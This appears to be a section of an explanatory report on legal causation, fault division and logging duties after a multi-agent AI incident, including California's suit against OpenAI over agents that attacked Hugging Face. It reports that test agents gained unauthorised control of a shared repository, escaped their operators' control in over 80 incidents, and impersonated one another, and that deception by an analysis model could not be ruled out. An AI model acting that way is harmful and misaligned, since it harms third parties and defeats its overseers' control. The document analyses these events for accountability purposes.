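The rules described here are mainly those of the United States, and the details vary between countries. A person who sues for negligence normally has to prove that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness. This resembles a leave-one-out test, but it removes careless conduct rather than a message. If Scout's developer skipped a safety test, the person suing has to show what would have happened if the developer had run it. Even a version of Scout that passed the test might have sent the same false claim.

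Civil courts generally require proof that something is more likely than not, and an estimated effect can be converted to that standard. Let *p*₁ be the probability of harm with the original message and *p*₀ the probability with the replacement. Given that the harm happened, the probability that the replacement would have prevented it is at least

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁.

If Scout's claim raised the probability of payment from 0.2 to 0.9, the lower limit is 0.7/0.9, or 78%, which passes. If it raised the probability from 0.5 to 0.9, the lower limit is 44%, so the re-runs alone don't settle the matter. Sampling error makes both figures less certain. The result also concerns only the message, so the claimant would still have to connect the message to somebody's carelessness.

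The but-for test fails for redundant causes such as Scout's and Archivist's claims. American courts have faced this problem in cases such as those where two fires merged and either alone would have destroyed a house. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, treats each such cause as a factual cause. Neither agent's developer could therefore escape liability by arguing that the other agent's claim would have been enough on its own.

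Sometimes the record doesn't show which careless act caused the harm. In *Summers v. Tice*, a 1948 California case, two hunters fired carelessly in the same direction and a pellet hit a man's eye. The court required each hunter to prove that the pellet was not his. A court might use similar reasoning if two companies were careless, their agents each sent Coordinator a false claim, and the log didn't show which claim Coordinator had read.

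#### Dividing the bill

After establishing who is liable, a court may have to decide how much each party pays. Under *comparative fault*, a judge or jury assigns each party a percentage of the fault, based on how careless it was and on its causal connection to the harm. Under *joint and several liability*, the victim can collect the full amount from any liable party, which can then seek contributions from the others.

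Suppose that four companies own the agents in the payment run, and the unauthorised payment is €6,000. The fault percentages here are invented:

| Agent's owner | Amount by Shapley share | Fault | Amount by fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scout's | €500 | 40% | €2,400 |
| Archivist's | €500 | 20% | €1,200 |
| Coordinator's | €2,500 | 30% | €1,800 |
| Executor's | €2,500 | 10% | €600 |

If Scout's owner is bankrupt, joint and several liability makes the other owners cover its €2,400 share. If each owner is liable only for its own percentage, the victim loses that money. States combine these rules differently. California uses joint and several liability for economic losses such as this one, but not for non-economic losses such as pain and suffering.

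Gabison and Xian say that courts could divide liability among several providers according to their contributions to the harm, but disfavour doing so because those contributions are hard to estimate. When courts can't separate the causes, they apply joint and several liability. Better attribution might make division more practical, and companies whose agents work together have a reason to want it. Gabison and Xian advise these companies to agree by contract how to divide liability.

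#### Why courts look to companies

An agent has no money to pay damages, and Reid and colleagues point out that liability and dismissal do not deter it. According to Gabison and Xian, attempts to treat an AI system as a separate legal entity have failed, and the software provider is usually liable. If a court treats the agent as a product, the provider may be liable even if it took care, but if the court treats it as a service, the victim usually has to prove negligence. The company that uses the agent may also be liable for choosing or supervising it carelessly.

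Srinivasan, writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* in June 2026, explains that a California law, AB 316, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

If one company runs all the agents, dividing the harm among them makes no difference to the victim. OpenAI ran all of the roughly 1,200 agents on the board, so their combined share would belong to OpenAI however an investigator divided it. Message-level shares matter to liability mainly when the agents have different owners, or when a company argues that an outsider's message was to blame.

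### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC over the Hugging Face attack. The state accuses them of unlawful business practices and creating a public nuisance (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). The complaint mentions about 700 attacking agents, but the case doesn't depend on which of them sent the decisive message. The state argues that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments poorly and misled the public. It considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's security practices (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026).

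The evidence about early July seems more relevant to this argument than how credit is divided among messages. When OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July, it had already found that agents had gained unauthorised control of the shared repository. A score for a later message cannot show what the company knew then or whether its response was reasonable.

According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The state also accuses the company of stonewalling its investigations (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack*).

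California wants court orders to stop the alleged practices, repayment of improperly obtained money, the surrender of any resulting profits, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. Counting violations raises a problem much like that of counting messages. If the court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. If it counted every person a misleading statement reached, the penalties could be far larger.

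### Records that cross company boundaries

Srinivasan argues that liability becomes much harder to establish when a coordinator made by one company chooses other companies' agents during a run. Product law has rules for makers of components, but these were written for components that somebody selected in advance. Rules that make an employer liable for a worker's actions require someone who authorised the work, but one agent may have selected another without any person choosing it. Courts can hold several wrongdoers liable together, but without a record of what the agents sent each other, they have little basis for dividing the fault.

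She proposes that regulators require a log of every handoff, showing which agent acted, its instructions, its output and its developer. She also wants verifiable identities for agents, and rules for dividing liability between their developers. One option is to presume that the coordinator's developer is primarily responsible unless it proves otherwise. That would give victims an obvious company to sue. But Gabison and Xian warn that if liability falls only on the coordinator, the developers of the other agents have no incentive to improve them. The presumption would work better if the coordinator's developer could recover money from the other developers.

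Handoff logs would in many cases show who told whom what, but they would not by themselves show what difference a message made. METR's team had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board and still could not calculate shares, because it could not run the model. A duty to keep logs should therefore come with a duty to preserve the model and its settings after a serious incident. According to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026), 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI in August 2026 to preserve all materials relating to the attack, which seems broad enough to include the model.

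Reid and colleagues recommend that companies whose agents interact keep a shared, tamper-evident log, with each company signing the part that covers its own agents. A signature shows that the company stands by its record, but it doesn't prove that the recorded event happened. Verified identities matter too, because on the Hugging Face attackers' board, any agent could post under any name, and one accidentally impersonated another and triggered an unwanted action. Some agents then began to sign their messages, but by the end of 13 July only 429 messages had signatures.

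#### What EU law requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to record events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require the systems' providers and users to keep the logs they control for at least six months. These duties may not preserve the messages an attribution needs. Many agent systems are not high-risk under the Act, and Article 12 doesn't expressly require the full text of every message between agents. The Act also exempts much research and testing done before a system reaches the market, which may include tests like OpenAI's. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, so anyone relying on them would need to check which date applied to the run.

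The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly includes software and covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A victim must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence in a form that people can understand. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect or a causal link that the victim has shown to be likely. The company can rebut these presumptions. When several companies are liable for the same damage, they are jointly and severally liable.

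These rules could help someone injured by a multi-agent system, because the victim would not have to reconstruct the effect of every message. They would not help with the unauthorised payment, because the directive covers injury, damage to property and the loss of data not used professionally, but not purely financial loss. Only individuals can claim compensation, so a company in Hugging Face's position would need to rely on other laws.

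### What to disclose before using an attribution as evidence

American federal judges consider whether an expert's method can be tested and how often it is wrong, following the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*. Attribution of messages is too new to have a generally accepted error rate, so the other side needs enough information to challenge the result. An attribution should disclose:

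- **The question.** State the unit, the outcome score, the replacement message and whether the result concerns one run or many. Explain where the replacement came from and what duty it assumes. "Scout was 8% responsible" is not an adequate description of a Shapley value of 1/12.
- **The record.** Say who selected it, how much is missing, and whether anyone altered or redacted it. OpenAI's first selection for METR contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. METR's team asked for more, and its account changed substantially when it got more.
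- **Identities.** Explain how the investigator matched each message to an agent, and each agent to the company that developed it and the company that ran it.
- **The re-runs.** Name the exact model and settings, and give the replay certificate. If there were no re-runs, say so prominently and don't describe a model's prediction as a test.
- **The numbers.** Give the number of re-runs, the interval around each effect and the number of messages tested, including those that showed no effect. Report which groups of messages the investigator withheld together.
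- **The sharing rule.** Explain why it suits the dispute and how the shares change under another reasonable rule. Say how the investigator treated repeated and split messages.
- **What stayed fixed.** List the permissions, task instructions, missing checks and missing warnings that were the same in every re-run. Otherwise a reader may think that the messages account for everything.
- **Who did the analysis.** METR's team relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although about 5% of the agents involved were running on that same model. The team disclosed this, along with the mistakes it had caught and its inability to rule out deception. It also disclosed that OpenAI had supplied free computing credits and could redact the report.
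- **The material for a second opinion.** Give the other side the trace, the replacements, the code and all the results, under confidentiality if necessary. If only the defendant can run the model, an independent expert should be able to choose some of the messages and replacements to test.
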